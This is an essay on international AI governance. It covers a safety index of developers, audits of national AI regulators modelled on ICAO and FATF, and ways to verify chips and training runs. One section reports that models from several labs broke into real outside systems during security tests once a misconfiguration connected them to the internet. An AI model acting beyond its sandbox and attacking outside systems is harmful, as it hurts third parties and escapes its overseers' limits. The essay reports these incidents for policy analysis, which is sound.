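In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger lines. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

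The index also shows that a state's laws are a poor substitute for evidence about its companies. Three Chinese developers had published no framework, so their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. Mistral, which is subject to the EU's much-praised rules, came last. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their weights and leave customers to add safety controls. The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers only in August, after the reviewers had finished collecting evidence. Even so, an assessor who inferred Mistral's practices from European law would have expected it to score much higher.

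### When the tests themselves failed

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) recounts that other companies disclosed incidents after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models entered real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A Meta model also attacked another company during a test.

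OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all published safety frameworks, and all were carrying out the kind of testing that a minimum condition on assessment would require. An assessor screening them on documents alone would have given them credit for this testing. The failures were in practical details such as network settings, which public frameworks rarely cover and which the assessor could not have checked from documents.

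The firms that test the most capable models and report what goes wrong will have the longest public record of failures, so the incidents don't show that companies with frameworks are more dangerous than companies without them. DeepSeek's silence, for instance, is not evidence that its tests are safer. An AI body that counted disclosed incidents against a state would give every member a reason to hide them.

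The known cases may also be a small share of all cases. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. That number indicates little about how serious the incidents were, but it suggests that a national register with three entries would be short more because of poor reporting than because of good safety.

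Several frank reports from investigations of past incidents would be better evidence than a well-drafted reporting law with no cases. An AI body could ask each frontier state for such reports. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations.

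Outside testers do not always provide a separate check. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the three companies' incidents involved the same testing vendor. Companies that appeared to have separate precautions may therefore have shared a weakness.

### How many non-compliant states would get in

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 30 states apply to join and 20 of them really meet the conditions. A desk screen passes 90% of the states that comply, missing a few because they publish little. It also passes 40% of those that do not comply, because their laws look good on paper. The body would then admit 18 compliant states and four non-compliant ones:

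*non-compliant share = (10 × 0.4) ÷ (20 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4) = 4 ÷ 22 ≈ 18%*

Now suppose that every state that passes the screen faces a second check, which passes 90% of compliant states and 10% of non-compliant ones. If the errors of the two checks are independent, an average of 16.2 compliant states and 0.4 non-compliant ones would pass both, and the non-compliant share would fall to about 2%.

A second review team improves the assessment much less if it reads the same documents as the first, because laws that misled one team will probably mislead the other.

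| Procedure | Compliant states admitted | Non-compliant states admitted | Non-compliant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk screen alone | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Second check with independent errors | 16.2 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Second check that catches half of the four | 16.2 | 2 | 11% |
| Second check that catches none of the four | 16.2 | 4 | 20% |

A second check that only repeats the first one's mistakes is slightly worse for the body than no second check, because it turns away some compliant states without catching any more non-compliant ones.

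The result also depends on how many applicants comply. If only ten of the 30 did, the same desk screen would admit nine compliant states and eight non-compliant ones, so almost half the members would be non-compliant. An independent second check would still cut that share to about 9%. Low compliance is the more realistic case for a new body, since the European Union, the United States, China and Norway would all have gaps to close today.

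In the original example, eight states fail the desk screen, although two of them comply. A body that treated every failure as final would wrongly refuse those two, which might then join a rival organisation with easier terms. It would do better to tell failed applicants which answers lacked evidence and let them supply more. States with no relevant law would still drop out at this stage, and the body could save its more expensive checks for the rest.

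Those checks have to use evidence that the applicant did not select for publication. Checking a claim about regulation could mean visiting the regulator, choosing case files at random and interviewing the staff who handled them. Checking a claim about training runs could mean examining records from the chips and data centres.

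## Auditing a state's regulatory system

Aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies already send teams to check whether governments regulate as well as they claim. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed doing the same for AI. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions instead of companies, and its members would refuse to import AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

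### The International AI Organization

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with companies and national regulators. Each state would then put the standards into its own law and enforce them through its own regulator. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, sketched one version, in which a state would have to license:

- models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, whose developers would describe their data, training methods and hardware to the regulator before they started;
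- companies that do large amounts of training, if they could show good security and a record of keeping the rules;
- data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips, whose operators would account for the chips they bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report frontier training runs.

IAIO auditors would check whether a state had adopted the standards and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. They would not normally inspect developers, because an international inspector who saw how a leading company trains its models could pass the methods on to their own country. The national regulator would serve as a "firewall" between the auditors and the developers. A state too small to afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the state would have to impose any penalties itself.

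It is less clear who would control the certificates. Trager and colleagues considered a UN agency, a public-private partnership and an independent non-profit, and based their outline on the non-profit. They suggested reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, alongside seats for other states, technical experts and civil society. This board would include rivals with commercial reasons to deny one another certificates. Given India's experience with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, letting any one member block a certificate would be unwise. Auditors could instead assess states against fixed criteria and publish their findings, which the board could overturn only by a large majority.

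Members would enforce the standards through trade. If a developer in an uncertified country trained a model and a company in a certified country built accounting software on it, other members would refuse the software because its supply chain included the uncertified model. The software company would then have a reason to change supplier, and the developer to lobby its own government for better regulation. Members could also stop selling AI chips to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues thought international trade law would allow such restrictions under its exceptions for safety and national security.

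The IAIO could make these trade rules a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. If every member's law already contained the bans, it would take effort not to enforce them. But one large market could leave and prompt others to follow. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, thought that a few major players could start the scheme and use access to their markets to draw in the rest.

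### How ICAO audits a regulator

The closest model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO reports that its auditors had examined the aviation authorities of 187 states by January 2025.

The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a safety system. The table gives world averages from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, based on 159 states.

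| Critical element | What auditors look for | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | A law that lets officials enforce rules and gives them access to aircraft, sites and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match international standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with defined functions, money and enough staff | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
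| 5. Guidance and tools | Written procedures and equipment for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Prompt correction of problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Elements 1 to 5 concern what a state has set up, and elements 6 to 8 concern whether it uses what it has set up. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 entries in the 2022–2024 period, and mark each one satisfactory or not. The score is:

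*effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100*

A state that satisfies 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70%. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average reached 69% in 2025. ICAO (2025) counted 86 states with a score of at least 75%.

ICAO's audit gives all 790 questions the same weight, so a state that failed only one would score 99.9%, even if that question concerned the power to ground a dangerous airline. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety. It also declares a "Significant Safety Concern" when a state creates an immediate risk by letting someone operate below the minimum standards. All member states then receive the technical details. An AI body would need a similar warning for cases where a regulator knowingly lets a developer run a model that has failed its safety assessment.

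ICAO audited states in a six-year cycle from 2005 to 2010, but since 2013 it has monitored them continuously. It chooses which states to audit each year based on their past results, air traffic and progress on known problems. Between audits, it can send a state a mandatory request for information, and a late or incomplete answer can itself count as a failure. Auditors may also return to a state to check whether it has fixed the problems they found.

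ICAO's auditors can check some things from headquarters, mainly laws, policies and written procedures. For most questions about how an authority works in practice, somebody has to visit. An AI body would need to make much the same distinction between documents and conduct after desk screening.

States have some control over how much of their audit results is made public. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that all member states had agreed to put their results online, but each could choose between a one-page chart and the full report. Authorised officials from other states could read the confidential version. That compromise would suit AI, because criminals could use a full account of a regulator's weaknesses to choose which company to attack.

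### How other states act on poor results

ICAO has no power to close a country's access to foreign airports. Governments do that themselves, using ICAO's standards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign aviation authorities after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, according to its *Order 8430.24A*. The FAA places a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country may continue existing service to the United States under closer supervision but may not expand it. Those with no existing service may not start one with their own aircraft and crews.

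In 2022 the FAA began imposing part of the penalty earlier. According to its policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), it now freezes services at current levels as soon as it notifies an authority of a safety concern and a planned reassessment. It also stops accepting approvals that the authority issues under bilateral agreements. A country under investigation therefore gains less by delaying.

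The European Union publishes a list of banned airlines, and the European Commission can add every airline from a country whose aviation authority fails in its duties. In June 2026 the list included 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight. Only six were banned for their own safety failings, and the other 22 were Russian.

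China applies the same standards, recognising foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum, as Trager and colleagues note. The United States, the European Union and China have thus tied access to their airspace to a common standard without agreeing on foreign policy. China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and France all lend experts to ICAO's audit programme. This is some of the best evidence that politically opposed states can audit regulators together, although states do not have to reveal strategic technology to explain how they license pilots.

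The American penalty might also work better for AI than the IAIO's import ban. If a state failed its audit, members could leave its existing AI products on the market but refuse new models until the state had fixed the problem. Governments would be more willing to impose this penalty because hospitals and companies that depended on the old models could keep using them.

### Money laundering and shipping

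The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) goes further than ICAO in assessing a state's laws separately from how they are applied. Officials from other countries' finance ministries, regulators and police forces read the state's laws, then visit to interview the people who apply them. FATF members discuss the draft report before adopting it, so the state can challenge a finding but cannot decide the result alone.

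The FATF gives each country two sets of ratings. Technical compliance covers the laws and institutions that its 40 recommendations require, and each rating runs from compliant to non-compliant. Effectiveness covers 11 results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money, and each rating runs from high to low. A country with excellent laws but no convictions rates well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness. Trager and colleagues expected the IAIO to assess results similarly.

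The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list if they have agreed to a plan to fix them, and monitors their progress. It puts the countries that pose the greatest risk on a black list and calls on other governments to protect their financial systems. Banks then check payments linked to a listed country more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive.

The Financial Action Task Force's conditions for membership come closer to a safety test than anything in the main AI bodies. A candidate must be important to the international financial system, commit politically to the task force's standards and undergo an evaluation, and the existing members decide by consensus. China and Saudi Arabia are both members, as was Russia until its suspension in 2023, so democracy is evidently not a requirement. But the importance requirement keeps most countries out, and consensus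 gives each member a veto.

Regional bodies evaluate countries outside the FATF against the same standards as its members. Similarly, an AI governance body could audit a host state that it had not yet admitted, or one that did not want to join, and publish the result.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits how states carry out its rules on shipping. It cannot punish them, but if a state falls short of key standards, foreign ports may refuse or detain its ships. Other countries' ships may also face extra inspections and delays after visiting that state's ports. AI regulators could do something similar by testing models from a poorly rated state more thoroughly before allowing them on the market. This would be milder than a ban and would need no new treaty.

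### Do audits change how states regulate?

States have improved on paper faster than in practice. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score for ICAO's first five elements, which concern laws, staff and procedures, rose by 9.6 percentage points, while the average for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues rose by only 3.7. By 2024, West and Central Africa had almost caught up with Europe on legislation (82.6% against 84.5%), but it scored 35.7% on resolving safety issues, about half of Europe's 70.5%.

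Part of the explanation is that adopting a model law costs a ministry much less than keeping experienced inspectors. But some states also write for the auditors. In its reviews of air traffic services, ICAO found that authorities often drafted technical guidance to mirror the audit questions. These authorities could then show auditors a document on every topic, but their own inspectors could not tell from the guidance what to verify or how.

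According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), ICAO taught more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that exist formally from those that people really use. The training prepared them for new audit questions that took effect in August 2026.

States can also lose progress they have made. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 states had improved, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 had declined, by an average of 15.3. These figures may overstate how often regulators get worse, because ICAO chooses which states to audit partly by risk and updates its questions. Even so, the declines are a strong reason to repeat audits after admission.

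*Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that Nigeria's aviation safety score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% after an ICAO mission in April 2026. The eight-day mission checked whether Nigeria had fixed known problems. Such a visit is a good way to confirm that a state has corrected old failures, but it is less likely than a full audit to find new ones.

The threat of losing access to a market seems to improve compliance. In its first assessments, the FAA found deficiencies in two thirds of the authorities it examined, and by 2022, 90% of rated countries met the standards. However, the FAA drops countries from its ratings when they have no air service to the United States and little contact with the agency. A country that failed and gave up on the American market would eventually be dropped, which would raise the success rate without any improvement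 in safety.

Kyrgyzstan stayed on the EU Air Safety List for 20 years. After a 2016 audit, ICAO and experts from several countries, including the United States and Ukraine, helped it resolve a Significant Safety Concern. The EU removed the last Kyrgyz airlines from the list in June 2026 and credited the country's progress in oversight (European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026)). ch-aviation (2026) reported that the Kyrgyz aviation authority had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban. Listing influenced what the regulator did, but two decades is far too long for AI, and the help from foreign experts may have mattered as much as the ban.

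It is harder to show that audits prevent accidents. ICAO compares the falling number of fatal accidents with the number that would have occurred at the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999, but acknowledges that better technology and other measures also contributed to the decline. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described an ICAO analysis that linked regional accident rates to weak licensing, surveillance and follow-up. Richer regions tend to have newer aircraft as well as better inspectors, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of oversight, let alone of audits.

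The record on money laundering has a similar gap. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Those figures measure technical compliance, and the researchers concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), which they also cite, found that agreements enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to work. But governments may choose such enforcement for problems they already care about, in which case the enforcement would explain only part of the success.

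### What an AI audit team would inspect

An AI audit team would have to visit every agency involved in a decision, because the institute that tests models often has no power to stop them. In the United States, auditors would have to examine both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the export-control rules to learn that the government can restrict models through those rules but does not require testing.

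The checks below apply ICAO's approach to the minimum conditions for admission. They are an original adaptation and not part of the IAIO proposal.

| What the state claims | What auditors would examine | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over developers | Demands for information that the regulator sent to companies, and the replies | Companies ignored requests without penalty |
| Competent staff | Payroll, vacancies, training records and access to compute for testing | The developer's employees run all the tests |
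| Safety assessments | Complete case files, including raw results and objections from evaluators | Approval came before testing finished, or every file has the same wording |
| Power to halt | Past orders, or a timed exercise with a developer | Officials do not know who can sign an order at night |
| Security of weights | Dates of domestic security audits and proof of repairs | The same weakness appears year after year |
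| Incident reporting | The official register, compared with incidents known abroad | Foreign victims reported incidents that the register omits |

Auditors should choose the case files themselves. Suppose a regulator has 40 files and handled four of them badly. A team that reads ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one bad file:

*1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70*

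If a regulator has 40 files on frontier models and four are flawed, an auditor who reads ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one flawed file. Reading 20 raises the chance to about 95%. If the regulator chose the ten files, it could leave out all four flawed ones. Few states have many frontier models, so auditors could often read every file.

Auditors should also interview evaluators without their managers present. An evaluator could explain how much time the developer allowed for testing, which requests it refused and whether anyone changed a conclusion. Employees of an authoritarian government might not answer freely, nor might officials in a democracy who fear losing their jobs, so auditors could compare the answers with emails and the dates on test results.

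The regulator's files would contain sensitive information, especially where a model had shown dangerous capabilities. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, which began to consider national intelligence after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA limited access to this intelligence to a few employees, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and punished leaks. An AI body could let auditors read files only inside the regulator's offices, with technical details redacted. However, auditors would need to see enough to follow the regulator's decision, and a regulator could use redactions to hide embarrassing facts.

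### Where the aviation comparison breaks down

Auditors are scarce even in aviation. ICAO had 114 auditors at the end of 2024 and said that demand for its audit work exceeded its capacity. It carried out 20 audit activities in 2025 and recorded seven postponements. There are fewer experts in AI, and much of the expertise is in the companies that regulators supervise. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has an incentive to be lenient with the regulator that approved that developer's model.

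An AI body could concentrate its experts on a few states. Detailed audits of the United States and China alone would cover the regulators responsible for most of the notable models. For most states that host data centres, a smaller team could examine the rules on those centres, since this requires less knowledge of how models work. Small states could share a regulator, as some already do in aviation, although each would remain responsible for the result.

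Auditors can only compare a regulator's work with a standard. Aviation standards rest on decades of engineering experience, while AI evaluators still cannot certify a model as safe. An institute might follow every agreed procedure and still approve a dangerous model. Certification could reduce carelessness, but members should not treat a certificate as proof that a country's models are harmless.

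AI also changes faster than aviation regulators usually work. ICAO's member states adopted rules on air traffic controller fatigue in 2016, which took effect in 2020. By the end of 2024, only 52% of states had set limits on working hours or similar restrictions, and 30% could show that they monitored them. At that pace, if an AI standard were adopted today, about half of the world's regulators would have implemented it by 2034.

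Audit results also lose value quickly. The FAA considers its assessments unreliable after two years without regular contact with the foreign authority, and ICAO's new head of monitoring wants to explore time limits on old results. An AI certificate should probably expire within a year, and sooner if a regulator loses its key staff or a developer releases a model with new dangerous capabilities. The body would have to audit the few frontier states almost continuously.

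Military work is the largest gap. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, arguing that private companies do most frontier development and that arms control would take much longer to negotiate. Both points are reasonable, but a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry and keep its civilian certificate. Civil aviation law also exempts military aircraft, but a military AI model would be easier to move into civilian use than a bomber, because the military could copy it onto a company's computers.

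A narrower exemption would help. It could end as soon as anyone used a military model, or a copy of its weights, in a civilian product. Commercial data centres could also remain subject to the ordinary rules when they rented machines to the armed forces, though some details could stay secret. Neither change would reveal a hidden military training run.

Import controls are another weak point. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods. Unlike an aircraft, it can arrive over the internet, and a seller can build on an open-weight model without naming it. The IAIO's outline would cover any AI involved in developing a product, so a customs officer might have to ask which model had helped to design a car. Members could begin with companies that openly sell access to large models, because these suppliers are easy to identify, and accept that they would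 miss some others.

The penalty would also be hardest to use against the states that matter most. The United States could restrict airlines from a small country with little harm to itself. If the United States failed an AI audit, other members would have to refuse models from the world's largest producer, and most would look for a reason not to. A public finding or a delay for new models would be a formally weaker penalty, but governments might use it.

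### The proposal since 2023

No government has created the IAIO, and no international body yet certifies how states regulate AI. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. The Bletchley summit in November 2023 produced a declaration instead. Later research, including Belfield's plan for chip imports, kept the idea of certification.

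The plan also assumed that leading AI states would soon have licensing, or something close to it, that an international body could harmonise. This has only partly happened, since US federal vetting is still voluntary. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, governments did not provide for anyone to audit the national authorities whose safety standards companies promised to follow.

A few of the governments that signed in Paris could start by auditing one another on a trial basis. They would not need an import ban or a new treaty, since ICAO only reports what it finds and lets each state decide how to respond. The International Network of AI evaluators could supply the first auditors. A trial among friendly governments would reveal little about whether China and the United States would open their files to each other's auditors, but it would produce a tested list of questions that both could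 examine before deciding.

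## Checking declarations about chips, data centres and training runs

An auditor who reads a regulator's files learns what a developer told the regulator. Verifying this requires checking which chips the developer has, where they are and what they computed. A state that joined an AI body would declare these things, much as a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its factories. The other members would want evidence that the declaration was true and complete.

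### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Inspectors who visit only the listed sites can confirm that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete, because they could miss a secret programme elsewhere.

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities and found the material where Iraq said it was. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had been inspecting.

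The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol tells the IAEA about its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also go at short notice to places where the state has declared no nuclear material, and take environmental samples to check for traces of enrichment. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But the protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and each state could decide whether to accept it. An AI body would do better to include such powers in its founding agreement.

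*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the agency's tools with a possible AI counterpart. Collecting information about a whole industry should work well for AI, because a data centre needs chips, power and cooling equipment from suppliers who keep records. Environmental sampling has no obvious equivalent, because a finished training run leaves no residue in the building. Verifiers therefore need evidence recorded while the chips were running.

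Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from an IAEA framework and broke the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared computing happen as described?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Did known data centres also do computing that nobody declared?
- Are there data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared?

An honest declaration can still show that a state broke a rule, for example if it lists a model that the state deployed without the required approval. A state that wanted to cheat in secret would look for the question that verifiers were worst at answering, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part.

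### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose a state declares a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. The run needs:

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days*

That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The next table repeats the calculation for the lower thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵) and the superintelligence draft treaty (10²⁴). The power figures are based on the estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

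| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |

Verifiers can use the same arithmetic to check whether a data centre's declared work accounts for all its chips, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. For example, a data centre with 40,000 chips has 4 million chip-days available in 100 days. If its operator declares 2.9 million for the training run, 0.9 million for answering users' requests and 0.1 million for idle time and repairs, then 0.1 million chip-days, or 2.5% of the total, are unexplained.

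The unexplained share looks small, but it would be enough for a training run of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a run would be below the EU's threshold but far above the one in the draft treaty. An AI body that sets a lower threshold therefore needs more precise accounting.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months. They call these "layers" because a state could use several at once, and in principle it could use any one of them to answer all four questions. The readiness column below is based on their assessment and on the prototypes of 2026.

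| Layer | What it observes | Readiness | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Commercial versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them | Control over the chips' basic software, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that passes between chips or servers | Designs and early pilots | Devices on cables inside the data centre |
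| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Prototypes on single chips | Sensors near the chips, and secure machines for re-running samples of work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start soon | Regular private contact with staff |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | Could start soon | Permission to question staff on agreed subjects |
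| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Already in use | None |

Security features in chips would give the most direct view of how the chips are used. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job. Confidential computing would let verifiers run a test on a developer's model without seeing the model. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024, and most hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion.

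Less demanding uses of confidential computing are already possible. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code on private data from more than one organisation, after all sides had inspected the code. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for checks on commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand the United States or China.

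Network taps and analogue sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the AI chips. Operators could add them to existing data centres, and engineers from both sides could inspect simple devices more easily than a processor with billions of parts. But precise measurements might require a device for every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. A sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. The strongest taps would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips.

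Sensors work best when verifiers also re-run some of the declared work. Verifiers pick random pieces of it, repeat them on secure machines and compare the results. This shows whether the declared work was real and how much computing it required. The sensors measure how much computing the chips did in total, and a large difference between that total and the amount the declared work required suggests undeclared work.

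The other three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably omit most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government could still confine a secret project to a small, carefully vetted group, and such a project will need fewer people as AI takes over more research and engineering.

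Each layer of verification makes the others harder to evade. A state that tampered with its chips would need help from designers or factory staff, any of whom might talk to a verifier. A state that built an underwater data centre to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees could become witnesses.

The six layers are not fully independent, though. Both kinds of external device depend on secure machines to analyse what they record, and a flaw in those machines could undermine both. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. For now, an AI body would have to rely mainly on employees, intelligence agencies and inspectors.

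### Physical access as a substitute for new technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that most of the verification approaches they reviewed needed years of research, but that increased access, such as letting inspectors visit data centres, could often substitute for them.

A chip could report its own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the response times limit how far it can be from each server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the report. Inspectors could instead visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart thought states could start these inspections immediately.

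Giving inspectors access could also help prevent large training runs. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out mostly text. Without seeing any code, inspectors could confirm that an operator had divided its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together.

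Visits are expensive, but remote checks could fill the gaps between them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video inspections of data centres that hold restricted American chips. Officials would review documents beforehand, and each camera would be in view of at least one other so that tampering would show up on the recording. Video is still weaker evidence than a visit, according to the paper.

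Verification will still require physical access to data centres, even with better technology. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, describes a system that operators could build from existing components and add to existing data centres. It would still need guards or cameras to monitor who enters and what equipment they touch, and inspectors to examine a random sample of the sensors and other devices.

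More automated checks may be possible soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would need special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Whichever technology proves best, people will have to enter buildings to install and guard it, so it is sensible to make consent to physical access a condition of admission now.

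### How many sites to inspect

Inspectors do not have to visit every declared data centre. If a share *p* of the sites break the rule and inspectors choose *k* sites at random, the chance that they visit at least one offender is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If 5% of sites break the rule, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 64% with 20 inspections (1 − 0.95²⁰) and about 90% with 45 (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). This assumes that there are many sites and that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. If they recognised only half, the chances would fall to about 40% and 68%.

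A state that concentrated its violation in one place would be harder to catch. If the violation is at one of 100 declared sites, 20 inspections have a 20% chance of including that site. The AI body should therefore inspect the largest sites every time and choose randomly among the rest. Repeated inspections also help. If the same 5% of sites remained in violation, four rounds of 20 inspections would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

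Inspectors can also check records of computing at random. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of revealing it, however many records there were. A government that wants to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it once, so even a moderate chance of detection may deter it if the penalty is heavy enough.

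None of these figures covers undeclared sites. Inspectors could visit every data centre on a state's list, find nothing wrong and still learn nothing about any the state left off.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden computing power would be the first part to fail as models needed less compute. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. In one study, a classifier found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

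By these figures, satellite images should usually reveal a site with the 29,000 chips for a 10²⁶ run, but analysts could easily miss one with the 2,900 chips for a 10²⁵ run. The smallest detectable size is uncertain, because the estimate rests on one piece of public research and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

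Investigators can also search for chips through the supply chain. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Many of these probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but a million chips working together could finish a 10²⁶ run in about three days, so the gap is too large to ignore. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

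New chips are much easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If members tracked every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would need to search for hidden stocks mainly when the agreement began. Every year without tracking adds to those stocks, so an AI body should start a chip register early, even if it cannot yet check how the chips are used.

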